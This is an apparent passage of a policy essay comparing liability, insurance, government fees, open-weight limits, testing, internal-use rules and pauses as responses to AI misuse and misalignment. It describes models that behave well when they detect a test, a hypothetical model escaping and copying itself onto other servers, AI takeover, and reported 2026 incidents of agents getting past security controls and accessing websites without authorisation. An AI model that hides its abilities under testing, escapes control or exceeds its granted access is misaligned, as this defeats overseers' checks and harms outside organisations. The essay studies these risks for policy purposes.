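A developer that tests its model for deception and finds some has created evidence against itself. A victim's lawyer can use the results to show that the model caused the harm, and possibly that the company knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages even under existing law. The developer can cite its testing as proof of reasonable care, but Ramakrishnan expects that fear of lawsuits will still discourage companies from investigating risks and disclosing what they find.

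Strict liability would only partly solve this problem. Proof of carelessness would matter less, but victims' cases would then depend mostly on proving that the model caused the harm. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer choosing how to release a model that hackers might misuse. If customers use the model through the developer's servers, the developer's records may show who used it for an attack. If the developer publishes the weights, victims will struggle to prove which model the attacker used. Publishing the weights therefore gives the developer more protection from lawsuits, even though it is the riskier choice. Under negligence, a jury might at least hold that choice against the developer.

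This disincentive is strongest when outsiders can't discover the danger for themselves. A company whose network logs recorded an intruding agent can show that a break-in happened without the developer's help, but only the developer may be able to find out whether a model behaves well because it is safe or because it has noticed that somebody is testing it. Ramakrishnan is especially worried about misalignment because society depends on a few companies to understand a risk that is still poorly understood. The problem is also worse where no regulator compels companies to test. Carmakers and chemical companies have such duties, but AI developers have few beyond the safety plans and incident reports that recent laws in California and New York require.

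Weil's punitive damages could make the disincentive much stronger. In the table, raising the chance of catastrophe from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 adds $90 billion to the damages. An internal memo supporting the higher figure would be very expensive for the developer if a jury saw it, so a manager might prefer that nobody wrote it. Under Weil's proposal, the jury would also consider what the developer should have known, so ignorance would not be a complete defence, but without the memo the jury would have much less evidence.

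Ramakrishnan suggests several ways legislators could make ignorance of risks more expensive. A developer could owe extra damages if it had failed to discover and disclose a harm, or if it hadn't hired independent experts to look for that kind of risk. After a catastrophe, directors who hadn't hired such experts could be personally liable. A developer could also face penalties for omitting a precaution that a comparable company had taken.

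He doubts that even these measures would outweigh the incentive to stay ignorant. He wants the law to require developers to investigate their models' risks, and to give independent experts or officials the power to check, before anyone is hurt, that they do so. In 2024 he suggested that detailed rules of this kind might be premature because highly dangerous abilities had not yet emerged, but by 2026 he thought they were emerging.

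## What insurance and shared liability add

Insurers might do some of this checking, because they lose money when a model they cover does harm. Insurance also raises the amount victims can collect, which is A in the deterrence formula (a company's assets plus its insurance).

A developer has little reason to buy insurance against a disaster that would bankrupt it. If it owns $20 billion and causes $40 billion of damage, the victims bear the half it can't pay, so insuring that half would only cost the developer money. The law therefore has to make the insurance compulsory. It also has to make developers liable, because a company that nobody can successfully sue has nothing to insure. Weil and Arnold argued in *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) that insurance probably wouldn't work without liability, in response to a draft report by a California working group on AI policy that suggested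 it could.

### How insurance changes a developer's incentives

Suppose this developer's model has a 1% chance of causing the $40 billion disaster, and a new safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard is worth $200 million to society but only $100 million to the developer. Now suppose the law makes the developer buy $20 billion of insurance, which pays once the developer's own money has run out. The safeguard then also saves the insurer $100 million on average. If the insurer cuts the premium by that much, the developer gains the full $200 million.

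This works only if the insurer knows about the safeguard. Before selling a policy, the insurer can inspect the company, test its models or require certain precautions. It can also refuse to cover a reckless developer, which would shut the developer out of the business if insurance were compulsory.

But insurance can also make companies less careful, which economists call *moral hazard*. Suppose the possible disaster would cost only $20 billion, which the developer could afford to pay. Without insurance, halving the 1% risk would reduce the developer's expected losses by $100 million. If a policy covered the whole $20 billion and the premium didn't depend on safety, halving the risk would save the developer nothing.

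Trout offers a framework for predicting which effect will be stronger. Insurance can reduce harm only if companies would otherwise take too little care, perhaps because they couldn't pay for the harm, were racing their rivals or underestimated rare disasters. The insurer must also have the means and the motive to make them safer. This is most likely when the insurer specialises in one industry, covers a few companies for large sums and has no competitors who can copy its safety work. Studies of pollution insurance roughly fit this pattern. For small, frequent pollution, insurance sometimes made companies less careful, but for oil spills and leaking storage tanks it seems to have reduced the harm.

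The framework favours insuring AI developers against catastrophes that hurt outsiders. Trout gives the example of a model that escapes during testing, copies itself to other companies' servers and commits several major cybercrimes. A developer has commercial reasons to fix faults that annoy its customers, but much weaker ones to prevent a rare disaster that would mostly hurt strangers.

### The case for a mutual insurer

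Trout had expected developers' inability to pay to be the main problem, but he changed his mind after his $20 billion test because the largest developers could pay that much. He found Anthropic hard to judge in 2025. In October 2026, it was preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, and a $20 billion bill would be about 1% of that. However, Anthropic had also reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, most of which it couldn't cancel, and investors might value the company very differently after a disaster.

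Trout doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He thinks competition, overconfidence and the temptation to leave safety research to others do more to make developers careless. That may be right for a $20 billion disaster, but no developer could pay the damages from a pandemic that costs $2 trillion.

He would make insurance compulsory only for the few developers of the most advanced models, and only for specified catastrophes, such as biological attacks and the failure of critical infrastructure. Each developer would need about $2 billion or more of cover. The requirement could cover misuse as well as misalignment, because a developer can insure itself against being held liable for a criminal's attack, even though the criminal can't insure himself against it.

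The insurer would have to be financially strong and independent of the developer. Google and Microsoft already own *captives*, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, and a captive is unlikely to challenge its owner. Trout also rejects a broader requirement that many companies buy, say, $100 million of cover for all kinds of AI harm. Insurers would exclude catastrophes if they could, and otherwise would probably not study them closely.

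Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects few to offer much more than $500 million of cover. He prefers a *mutual*, an insurer owned by its customers, in this case the developers. It could borrow their engineers to assess risks, and its members would have a reason to object when one of them was careless. If the developers didn't form one, the government could force insurance companies to cover them jointly, at a higher price. At 10% of the sum insured, a very high rate for the industry, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year.

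Under a negligence rule, a single insurer for the whole industry might have an incentive to discourage its members from raising their standards. Courts often judge reasonable care by what other companies do, so lower standards could reduce the damages it has to cover. Trout therefore prefers strict liability for these catastrophes.

Trout has a professional interest in this market. He is a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that helps insurers price AI risk and provides AI cover. He says that he finished the research before he joined and that the company didn't pay for it.

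### The lessons of cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) are much less hopeful in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. They studied cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and similar incidents, and found that it had done little to make customers safer.

Insurers didn't know how often cyberattacks happened or what they cost, because companies kept most of them secret. Attackers also changed their methods. In 2019 and 2020 a wave of ransomware surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Insurers judged customers' security by long questionnaires that missed important technical details. They avoided closer inspection partly because they feared it would drive customers to competitors. Most premiums therefore depended on a company's revenue and industry, and companies that improved their security often got no discount. After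 an attack, the lawyers insurers supplied sometimes didn't want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, in case it came up in court.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect most of these problems to be at least as bad for AI, where experts agree even less about which safeguards work. They make an exception for harms such as driverless car crashes, which are visible and could be frequent enough for insurers to learn from. For other risks, they expect insurers to protect developers from lawsuits without making AI models much safer. They would prefer governments to require companies to report risks and incidents.

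Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replied that insurers can test an AI model cheaply by attacking it themselves, which they can't do with a nuclear power station. Cyber insurers have also improved, and now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on some essential safeguards. Even a crude premium rises as a company does more business, so it would discourage reckless expansion. Trout adds that by the 1970s nuclear insurers, with very little data, expected one serious incident in about 400 years of reactor operation. That estimate proved roughly right, whereas a government report had estimated one in 20,000 years.

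With a single compulsory insurer, customers couldn't leave for a competitor that asked fewer questions. The insurer still wouldn't know which safeguards work, and its tests might fail against the most worrying kind of misalignment. Trout argues that AI risk involves less of an intelligent opponent than cybercrime does, but he makes an exception for AI systems that scheme against their creators. If a model behaved well whenever it detected a test, its developer might get a lower premium for a dangerous product. Misuse also involves intelligent opponents, who would look for ways around the safeguards the insurer required.

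Insurers have been wary of covering AI. By April 2026, state regulators had reportedly approved more than 80% of their requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, think businesses could buy billions of dollars of cover for AI agents by 2030 if insurers cooperate. For extreme risks such as loss of control, they suggest options including a developers' mutual, government support and catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, also recommend these bonds for AI risks that ordinary insurance can't handle.

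### Making rivals pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a leading developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all of it, the other leading developers would have to pay the rest. American insurers already do something similar for the customers of insurers that go bankrupt. Riskier developers would owe larger shares, under a formula based on factors such as computing power, model size and revenue from AI.

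Suppose a developer with $20 billion causes $60 billion of damage. Under shared liability, the other developers owe the remaining $40 billion, and a rival responsible for 30% of that pays $12 billion. If the rival could halve a 1% chance of the disaster by sharing a safety tool, it would save $60 million in expected liability. Without shared liability, sharing the tool would save it nothing and might give up a commercial advantage. Friedman expects developers to respond by sharing such tools, agreeing on common precautions and paying for outside audits. He suggests an explicit exemption from competition law so that they can cooperate without legal risk.

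The obvious objection to shared liability is moral hazard, since a developer might take more risks if its rivals would pay for the damage. Friedman's simplest answer is to charge the rivals only after the responsible company has paid everything it can, so that it has no less to lose than before. He would consider exceptions where bankruptcy would itself be dangerous, for example because a less scrupulous competitor might acquire the company's technology. Each exception would weaken the incentive to be careful, though he suggests making the rescued company repay the money over time.

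Rivals may want to monitor each other but be unable to. OpenAI's competitors, for example, could not inspect the internal model that OpenAI blamed for the 2026 break-ins. Shared liability would work better if the law also gave independent auditors access to such models. Another weakness is that Friedman's formula sets each developer's share by computing power, model size and revenue. These measure a developer's size, so a developer that doubled its spending on safety might still owe the same share.

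### The nuclear precedent

The American nuclear industry combines compulsory insurance with shared liability under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Plant owners must buy $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 covered reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion altogether. Including the insurance and a 5% surcharge on those contributions, about $16.3 billion is available, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

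A nuclear plant's owner bears all the liability, even if a supplier was at fault, and after a severe release of radiation it must give up most of its legal defences. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* lists theft and sabotage among the incidents covered, so victims don't have to show whether anyone intended the harm. The insurance pool that provides the first $500 million employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. The premium for a site with one reactor averages about $1.1 million a year.

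The system has paid claims quickly. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area. But that accident, the most expensive so far, cost the insurers only about $71 million. No accident has required the other owners to contribute, so the shared layer is untested. Collecting the full amount from them would also take over six years, because no owner has to contribute more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year.

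The nuclear industry owes nothing above the limit, and Congress would decide whether to pay the rest. Critics call this a subsidy for dangerous plants. The 2011 Fukushima disaster involved three reactors and caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, whereas the American limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion. Legislators writing AI laws could adopt the shared payments without the limit.

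The nuclear model would fit AI imperfectly. If five developers had to provide the $15 billion that the owners of 95 reactors now share, each would owe $3 billion. Alphabet could easily pay that, but a start-up might not be able to. Experts on the congressional panel that Keith reported on also noted that different companies' AI systems may have similar vulnerabilities. One flaw could then cause several disasters at once, and the companies that were supposed to help each other pay would all need help themselves.

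### Where a larger pool stops helping

Weil estimates that making several parties jointly liable raises the largest harm they can pay for by less than a factor of ten. Friedman's proposal has a similar limit because only a few developers are very rich. Alphabet's backing would raise the amount a small start-up could pay by much more than that, but Alphabet and a handful of other companies together don't have ten times Alphabet's wealth.

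The table shows how much of the damage victims could collect if each developer had $20 billion and the victims were certain to win wherever a court survived.

| Threat | Harm | One developer | One developer with $20 billion of insurance | Five developers together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals or misaligned agents shut down a power grid | $50 billion | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| Terrorists use a model to start a pandemic | $2 trillion | 1% | 2% | 5% |
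| AI systems, or people who control them, take over | Beyond any court's reach | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Insurance and shared liability make a large difference for the power grid, whether the cause is misuse or misalignment. For the pandemic, they leave 95% of the harm uncompensated even under these generous assumptions. A pandemic would also cross borders, and countries differ over which law applies and how much victims should receive (Tran 2026, *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*).

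Private insurance gives developers no direct reason to prevent a takeover, even though they pay the premium in advance. An insurer bases its premium on the claims it expects to pay. Nobody could make a claim after a takeover, so the insurer has no financial reason to charge for that risk.

### Paying a government insurer in advance

Trout proposed in 2024 that a government act as insurer of last resort, covering AI disasters too large for private insurers. Developers of very large models would pay a fee for each training run, based on the expected cost of such disasters. If the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe were 1 in 100,000, the fee would be $100 million. Part of the money would go to safety research.

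The government would estimate the risks by regularly surveying experts, including the developers. Developers would want to understate the danger, so the government could leave out each developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee. Nobody can check most of the answers, so the survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that pays people more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. In theory, people earn the most by answering honestly if they expect most others to do the same. Trout says the method needs more testing.

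As an incentive, the fee avoids the limit on liability because the developer pays while the government still functions, whether or not a court would survive the disaster. Unlike Weil's punitive damages, it also doesn't depend on a near miss. But it can't compensate anyone after a takeover or human extinction, so for those risks it is in effect a tax on dangerous training runs. Trout accepts that governments are judgment-proof against existential risks too.

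The tax works only if the experts estimate the risk accurately. A car insurer that underestimates crashes loses money and corrects its prices, but experts who underestimate the chance of a takeover may learn of their mistake only when a takeover happens. Differences between very small probabilities also change the fee enormously. A one-in-a-million chance of human extinction would mean an $80 billion fee, which would amount to a ban for most companies. If the experts said one in a billion, the fee would be $80 million, and a large developer would hardly notice it.

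The fee also has to fall when a developer becomes more careful. Trout criticises the fees the government used to charge nuclear plants for its guarantee, because they depended only on a plant's maximum power and so gave owners no reason to run it safely. He recommends basing the AI fee on computing power, which could cause the same problem unless the survey also compared developers' precautions.

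Finally, the government can collect the fee only from developers within its reach. A thief who runs a stolen model won't pay it, and neither will a foreign state. Officials who plan to use AI to seize power can exempt their own project.

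## Which other policies suit each threat

Liability, insurance and fees make dangerous choices expensive but leave them to the developer. A government can also decide who may have a model and what its developer may do with it, or it can prepare the public for an attack. Which policy suits a threat depends largely on when the harm could start. An outside criminal can't misuse a model until its developer releases it or somebody steals it, but a misaligned model could do harm as soon as it is running, perhaps months before the first customer uses it.

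### Customer checks and usage monitoring

A developer that runs its model on its own servers can identify its customers, monitor their requests and close suspicious accounts. It can also limit a dangerous model to vetted users. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws. Selected companies used it to repair their own systems. Anthropic supported the work with $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations, according to Just Security.

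Such checks work only if the danger comes from a person who can't get an equally good model elsewhere, and even then people can sometimes get around them. On 9 June Anthropic released a public version of Mythos, called Fable 5, which passed risky requests to a weaker model. Three days later Amazon warned the White House of a way around the safeguards, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026).

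Better training may not prevent misuse. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that whether a request is harmful depends on context the model usually lacks. Each step of a phishing attack can look like ordinary marketing, and the steps' purpose is visible only in the attacker's own software, which combines them.

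Checks on customers can't prevent harm that a system causes before release, because it has no customers yet. They also do little after release, since an agent might steal on behalf of a customer who passed every check. Monitoring helps more, because a developer that records customers' requests can also record its agents' actions.

A model could judge a customer's intentions better if it could read their search history and other private data, but improving the checks this way could make misalignment more dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such designs give AI systems more access and authority, which increases the damage they could do if they went wrong. A designer who thinks only of misuse could easily miss this risk.

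### Security for model weights

People who fear misuse and people who fear misalignment both want developers to guard their models' weights. Limits on who can read the weights, and alarms when large files leave the company's network, would hinder both a thief and a misaligned system that tried to copy itself elsewhere.

The two groups would still build somewhat different defences. A company that worries only about thieves may concentrate on outsiders and careless staff and give its own AI agents free access to the internal network, while one that worries about misalignment has to restrict the agents as well.

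Securing a model's weights protects the public from misuse only until someone else publishes an equally capable model. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against relying on secrecy because a single leak could undo it. Security also doesn't protect against misuse by the developer's own leaders, who control access.

### Limits on open-weight models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot vet the users or take the model back. Governments could ban the release of models above a certain level of ability, require developers to remove dangerous abilities before release, or base the degree of openness on a risk assessment. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes the third option, after finding that developers have no common standard for deciding when to release a model openly.

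The main argument for limits is misuse. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to attack organisations in 14 countries. Ding and Anderson (2026) report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Chinese developers have since become more cautious. Tencent and Moonshot weakened the offensive hacking abilities of their latest models, and Alibaba released its newest flagship model without the weights. China's commerce ministry has proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure.

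It isn't clear how far China will go in restricting open-weight models. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for openness in AI, but also for security and control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reads this as a commitment to both aims and thinks the government hasn't yet decided how to balance them. The United States has not restricted Chinese open models so far. Officials have considered making American companies disclose that they use them, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

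Opponents doubt that limits work. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* centers on whether closing off one provider controls an ability or only determines who can use it easily. If a criminal can download a similar model from another country, an American ban delays him by a few hours, but it may deprive an American hospital of the model it uses to check its own software. Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, argued after the Mythos announcement that broad restrictions could leave computer systems less prepared for attack (Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*).

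American courts might also object to a licensing system for model weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, and wants any such system to include free speech protections in case they do.

How useful a limit is depends on whom it is supposed to stop:

- It can delay terrorists and criminals who couldn't build a capable model themselves.
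- It does little against a state that trains its own models, and may leave that state's targets with worse defences.
- It could help someone planning a coup, because fewer people outside the company or government would have comparable AI.
- It has mixed effects on misalignment. Nobody can recall a published model that turns out to be dangerous, but independent researchers need access to weights to find out why models misbehave.

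Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this conflict. They favour open models because these promote competition and give defenders good tools. If most companies relied on one model, a flaw in it would expose them all, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines that ran Microsoft Windows. But they accept that open models could make a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, harder to control. They recommend supporting openness cautiously while preparing to change that policy.

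One weakness of that recommendation is that a government that changes its mind can stop future releases but can't undo earlier ones. On testing, *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) points out that evaluators can take a closed model's safeguards into account, but have to assume that attackers will remove them from an open one. The paper recommends that the government develop tests for open models now, because officials without tests may panic and ban releases altogether.

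### Delay and public defences

The policy researcher Helen Toner argues that limits on the spread of AI can only buy time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she distinguishes the most advanced models at any moment from a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make smallpox. Training the most advanced model costs more every year, so governments can keep track of the few companies that can afford it. But the cost of reaching a fixed level falls quickly, so an ability that needs a huge data centre today may need only a good gaming computer in a couple of years.

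Toner compares a permanent ban on widely available dangerous AI to restricting uranium in a world where a nuclear bomb needed less of it every year. Inspectors would begin by monitoring a few enrichment plants and end up monitoring everyone with a large garden, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. The AI ban would likewise become more intrusive and less effective.

She calls the time between when an ability first appears and when it spreads an *adaptation buffer*, and wants governments to use it to build defences. Suppose a closed model learns to break into hospital networks in January, an open model can do the same in July, and hospitals need nine months to replace their vulnerable software. If they start in January, they are exposed from July to October. A rule that delays the open model by three months would prevent those three months of exposure. But if the hospitals start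 only when the open model appears, they are exposed for nine months with or without the delay.

Defenders may have only a short buffer before open models catch up with the best closed ones. The Stimson Center cites Lambert's estimate that open models trail by six to nine months, which would put an open equivalent of Mythos within a year of its announcement. That may be enough time for urgent software repairs. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that Mozilla and others could use Mythos to find and fix flaws before attackers did, and that a few weeks' head start might have been enough. Vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and systems for detecting new diseases take much longer, so work on them has to begin before anyone builds a model that makes them urgent.

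Public defences also work against attackers whom no AI rule can reach. For example, a company that makes DNA to order can refuse to produce a dangerous sequence whether the customer is a terrorist with an open model, a foreign agent or an AI system using a stolen credit card. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) recommends such defences as a complement to limits on development, which become less practical as the number of developers grows.

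Narayanan and Kapoor would centre AI policy on such defences, for misalignment as well as misuse. A hospital with well-protected computers is safer from both rogue AI agents and extortionists. They consider catastrophic misalignment speculative because they expect that a system that badly misunderstood its orders would fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones.

The events of 2026 partly support Narayanan and Kapoor. AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got past security controls and attacked other organisations' websites, but people stopped them and the damage was limited. However, the agents gained access to those websites without anyone granting it, so a company's reluctance to trust an unproven system is weaker protection than Narayanan and Kapoor suppose.

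Toner's argument for adaptation covers only misuse, and she is more doubtful about defences against misalignment. She says that humanity has long experience of adapting to dangerous tools, but none of facing machines more capable than itself. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a research group that expects a profound jump in AI capabilities, disputes the idea that advanced AI will spread slowly. If the group is right, society may have little time to adapt to either threat.

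The dispute is about how capable the misaligned system would be. Software patches would help against today's agents, but nobody knows whether they would stop a system better than every human programmer at finding new flaws. Both sides should still want the patches.

Governments have nevertheless neglected public defences. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that this is because defences need money from legislators and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can act alone to restrict a few AI companies. According to the Stimson Center, the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of the main American agency for civilian cybersecurity. Mythos also showed that AI can report flaws faster than people can repair them, so a government that pays for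 finding flaws may need to pay for fixing them too.

### Tests before release

A test for misuse measures whether a model helps people do something dangerous. In an *uplift trial*, for example, some novices plan a laboratory task with the model and others plan it without. If the novices with the model do much better, the developer can add safeguards or delay the release.

The United States tried several versions of government review in June 2026. An executive order on 2 June set up a voluntary process in which developers would share selected models with the government up to 30 days before release. Less than two weeks later, after Amazon's warning, the administration barred foreigners from using Mythos and Fable, which led Anthropic to withdraw both models for all users. The administration also delayed an OpenAI model. It had lifted both restrictions by the end of the month. Leicht and Phillips-Robins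 argue that review with unclear standards and uncertain legal authority is unlikely to make anyone safer, partly because a company's relations with officials may matter more than its tests.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept a voluntary review if it gives defenders time to prepare. They object to what they call extraordinary interventions, and look for three signs of them: the government acts on harms that haven't happened, restricts companies instead of the criminals, and bypasses the normal legislative process. After Mythos, one of the president's economic advisers proposed making companies prove a model safe before selling it, as drug companies must do with drugs. That would come much closer to an extraordinary intervention than a voluntary review does.

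Tests are less reliable against misalignment than against misuse. A model that a terrorist could misuse has no reason to hide its knowledge of viruses during a test, but a misaligned model may behave well when it detects one. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so developers could miss dangerous abilities as well as dangerous tendencies. A good result could then do harm by leading a company to give the model more freedom.

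A test just before release also comes too late, because the company has already trained the model and perhaps used it for months. To catch misalignment earlier, testers need access during training and before the company gives the model important work. They may also need to examine how the model works internally instead of relying on its behaviour.

### Rules for models used inside the company

Before any outsider has seen a developer's best model, the developer may use it to write code, run experiments and help train the next model. Rules for internal use could require the developer to tell a regulator about such a model, limit what its AI agents can access, record what they do and let independent experts inspect the records.

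These rules do almost nothing to stop outside criminals, except make theft harder. They may be the most important rules against misalignment, because they apply when the model first becomes able to cause harm. They could also expose leaders who use a model for their own ends, if the inspectors don't work for those leaders.

Rules about release can make the dangers of internal use worse, because a company that has to delay a model will probably keep using it with no outsider watching. Leicht and Phillips-Robins criticise the American focus on release because some of the most serious future risks may come from models that companies use internally. A delay aimed at misuse should therefore come with rules for internal use.

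### Licences, limits on training and a pause

A government can require a licence for training a very large model, cap the computing power that a developer may use, or ban the training of more advanced models. These rules are easier to enforce than most because so few companies produce advanced chips. According to *Mapping AI Policy*, Nvidia has between 80% and 95% of the market for AI chip design, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML supplies all the machines that print their finest patterns. Large data centres also use so much power that outsiders can detect them.

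These limits depend on the assumption that danger requires a lot of computing power. That is more plausible for loss of control, where people mostly fear the most advanced systems, than for terrorism, where an attacker needs only one fixed ability. Toner therefore sees chip controls as more promising for limiting who can train the leading models than for keeping old abilities from criminals. The controls could become less effective for either purpose if developers learn to do more with fewer chips, and export controls may already have pushed DeepSeek in that direction.

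People who want a pause usually see loss of control as the main threat. In their view, if nobody knows how to make a highly capable system safe, a licensing office can't know either, and no test or insurance policy can make up for that. Weil, who wants to rely on liability, conceded part of this premise in 2024, writing that no rules short of a global ban on models above some level of ability could guarantee the safety of arbitrarily capable AI.

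Leicht and Phillips-Robins report that by 2026 leading developers had floated a coordinated slowdown, while admitting that none of them could bring it about alone. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* opposes a pause but acknowledges that many of AI's biggest supporters and critics now want companies to stop advancing the technology until they understand where it is going. Its main objection is that a treaty didn't stop the spread of nuclear weapons and won't stop AI.

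That objection is weaker than it sounds, because a temporary pause could still be useful. Even a two-year delay would help if researchers used it to learn how to detect a deceptive model. A pause that binds only cautious developers is more worrying, since it would let the least cautious catch up or take the lead.

A pause also has some value against misuse. Criminals would still have every published model, but defenders would no longer face new abilities every few months. It is much harder to say whether that is worth giving up the medical and economic benefits of better models, though for someone who fears only fraud and hacking it probably isn't.

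Narayanan and Kapoor object to licences partly on moral grounds. They think a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe have no sound foundation. They also expect licences to concentrate the industry. Supporters of a pause could reply that doing nothing also imposes a controversial belief, that the risk is small, on people who would die if it were wrong.

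Having only a few AI developers helps if the main danger is a system that escapes control, because three developers are easier to supervise than three hundred. But if the main danger is people abusing AI, those few developers may become too powerful for anyone to supervise. A licensing law can reduce this conflict, though not remove it, by letting several bodies inspect developers and by publishing the standards.

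### Incident reporting

Hardly anyone in the debate opposes incident reporting in principle. Under such a scheme, developers tell a regulator about serious misuse or dangerous behaviour, and the regulator warns others who may face the same problem. Narayanan and Kapoor count reporting and whistleblower protection among the policies that help however AI develops. They complain that researchers know very little about how criminals use AI, and that the best-known public database of incidents depends on what journalists cover.

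The details of the law still depend on the threat. For misuse, a useful report describes the customer's method, so that other developers can look for it. For misalignment, it describes what the agent was supposed to do, what it did instead and what access it had. In misalignment cases, the law also has to cover near misses, including escapes that an engineer stops in time, because they provide valuable warning even when they cause no damage.

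Leicht and Phillips-Robins give another reason to make reporting compulsory. After the sudden restrictions of June 2026, an executive who learns that the company's next model can help design pathogens may hesitate to tell the government voluntarily. But even an honest company can't report a deception it hasn't noticed, so reporting works best alongside inspections.

### Rival states and international agreements

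Some people support rapid AI development because they fear that a rival state will gain a decisive advantage. They see a safety rule that slows their own country as a danger, so they want to know whether it would slow the rival as much. People who fear loss of control see the race to develop AI as a cause of the danger, because a developer that is afraid of losing has less time for safety work. They may favor even a rule that slows only their own country if it reduces the pressure to race.

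In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed different policies for states and terrorists. They expect a state to threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project if it seems about to give the rival overwhelming power. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend this idea against critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* and argue that the right stabilising measures could turn such threats into a form of deterrence. To keep dangerous AI from terrorists, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would track advanced chips, guard model weights and build safeguards into models.

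The division makes sense because terrorists have no data centre to sabotage, while states can train their own models. But deterrence requires each government to know roughly what its rivals are doing. If fear of sabotage drove states to hide their projects, inspectors and outside researchers would see less of them, and misalignment would be harder to detect. Toner objects to the other half of the plan. She doubts that chip tracking and safeguards can keep a given capability from terrorists indefinitely, though she doesn't object to using them to gain time.

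Toner also suspects that some advocates of strict limits talk about terrorists because AI takeover sounds eccentric. This "fig leaf", as she calls it, hurts their case. A listener who hears only about terrorists will reasonably assume that the limits must be permanent, and will object to the surveillance. Advocates who want a delay of a year or two while researchers work on loss of control would be more convincing if they said so.

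An international agreement could ease the race if each side could check that the other was complying. Toner thinks features built into chips are a promising way to check this, though they need much more work. An agreement on training does little about ordinary criminals. Police cooperation and shared warnings about software flaws are more useful against them.

Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried that countries will race at the expense of safety. They observe that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, because a careless country suffers most of the harm from its own nuclear accidents. This comparison works for an AI system that makes mistakes in a local hospital, but not for an agent that can attack computers in any country, because the careless country may not suffer most of the harm.

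Limits on a rival can also have unintended effects on allies. The Stimson Center noted that when the United States cut off foreigners from Mythos and Fable, other countries learned they could lose access to American AI at any time. Some may turn to Chinese models, over which American regulators have even less influence.

### Liability's place among these policies

In 2024 van der Merwe and other legal scholars disagreed with Gabriel Weil, a critic of their paper *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, about whether liability should lead or support the other policies. Van der Merwe and colleagues called liability's role important but subsidiary. They argued that it could fill the gap until legislators passed proper regulation, and afterwards encourage companies to do more than the rules required. They thought regulation would still be needed for the harms that lawsuits deter badly.

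Weil replied that liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. The usual economic remedy is a tax, but a tax works best when the government can measure the harmful activity. A tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage whoever emits it, whereas the risk added by one training run is hard to measure. AI harms are also often easier to trace to a particular company than climate damage is. Weil therefore thinks it makes sense to tax carbon but hold AI developers liable for the harm they cause.

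He also thinks regulators are good at making companies adopt known precautions but bad at making them invent new ones. This matters a great deal for misalignment, because the necessary precautions may not exist yet. His opponents can answer that nobody can sue after a catastrophe that destroys the courts, and the punitive damages he proposes for near misses only partly solve that problem.

The two positions are closer than they look. Weil would let a developer deploy a dangerous model only if it could buy insurance or persuade investors to set aside enough money. He admits that this is partly regulation. The requirement works like a licence, except that an insurer or investor decides who gets one. He also accepts direct rules where liability fails.

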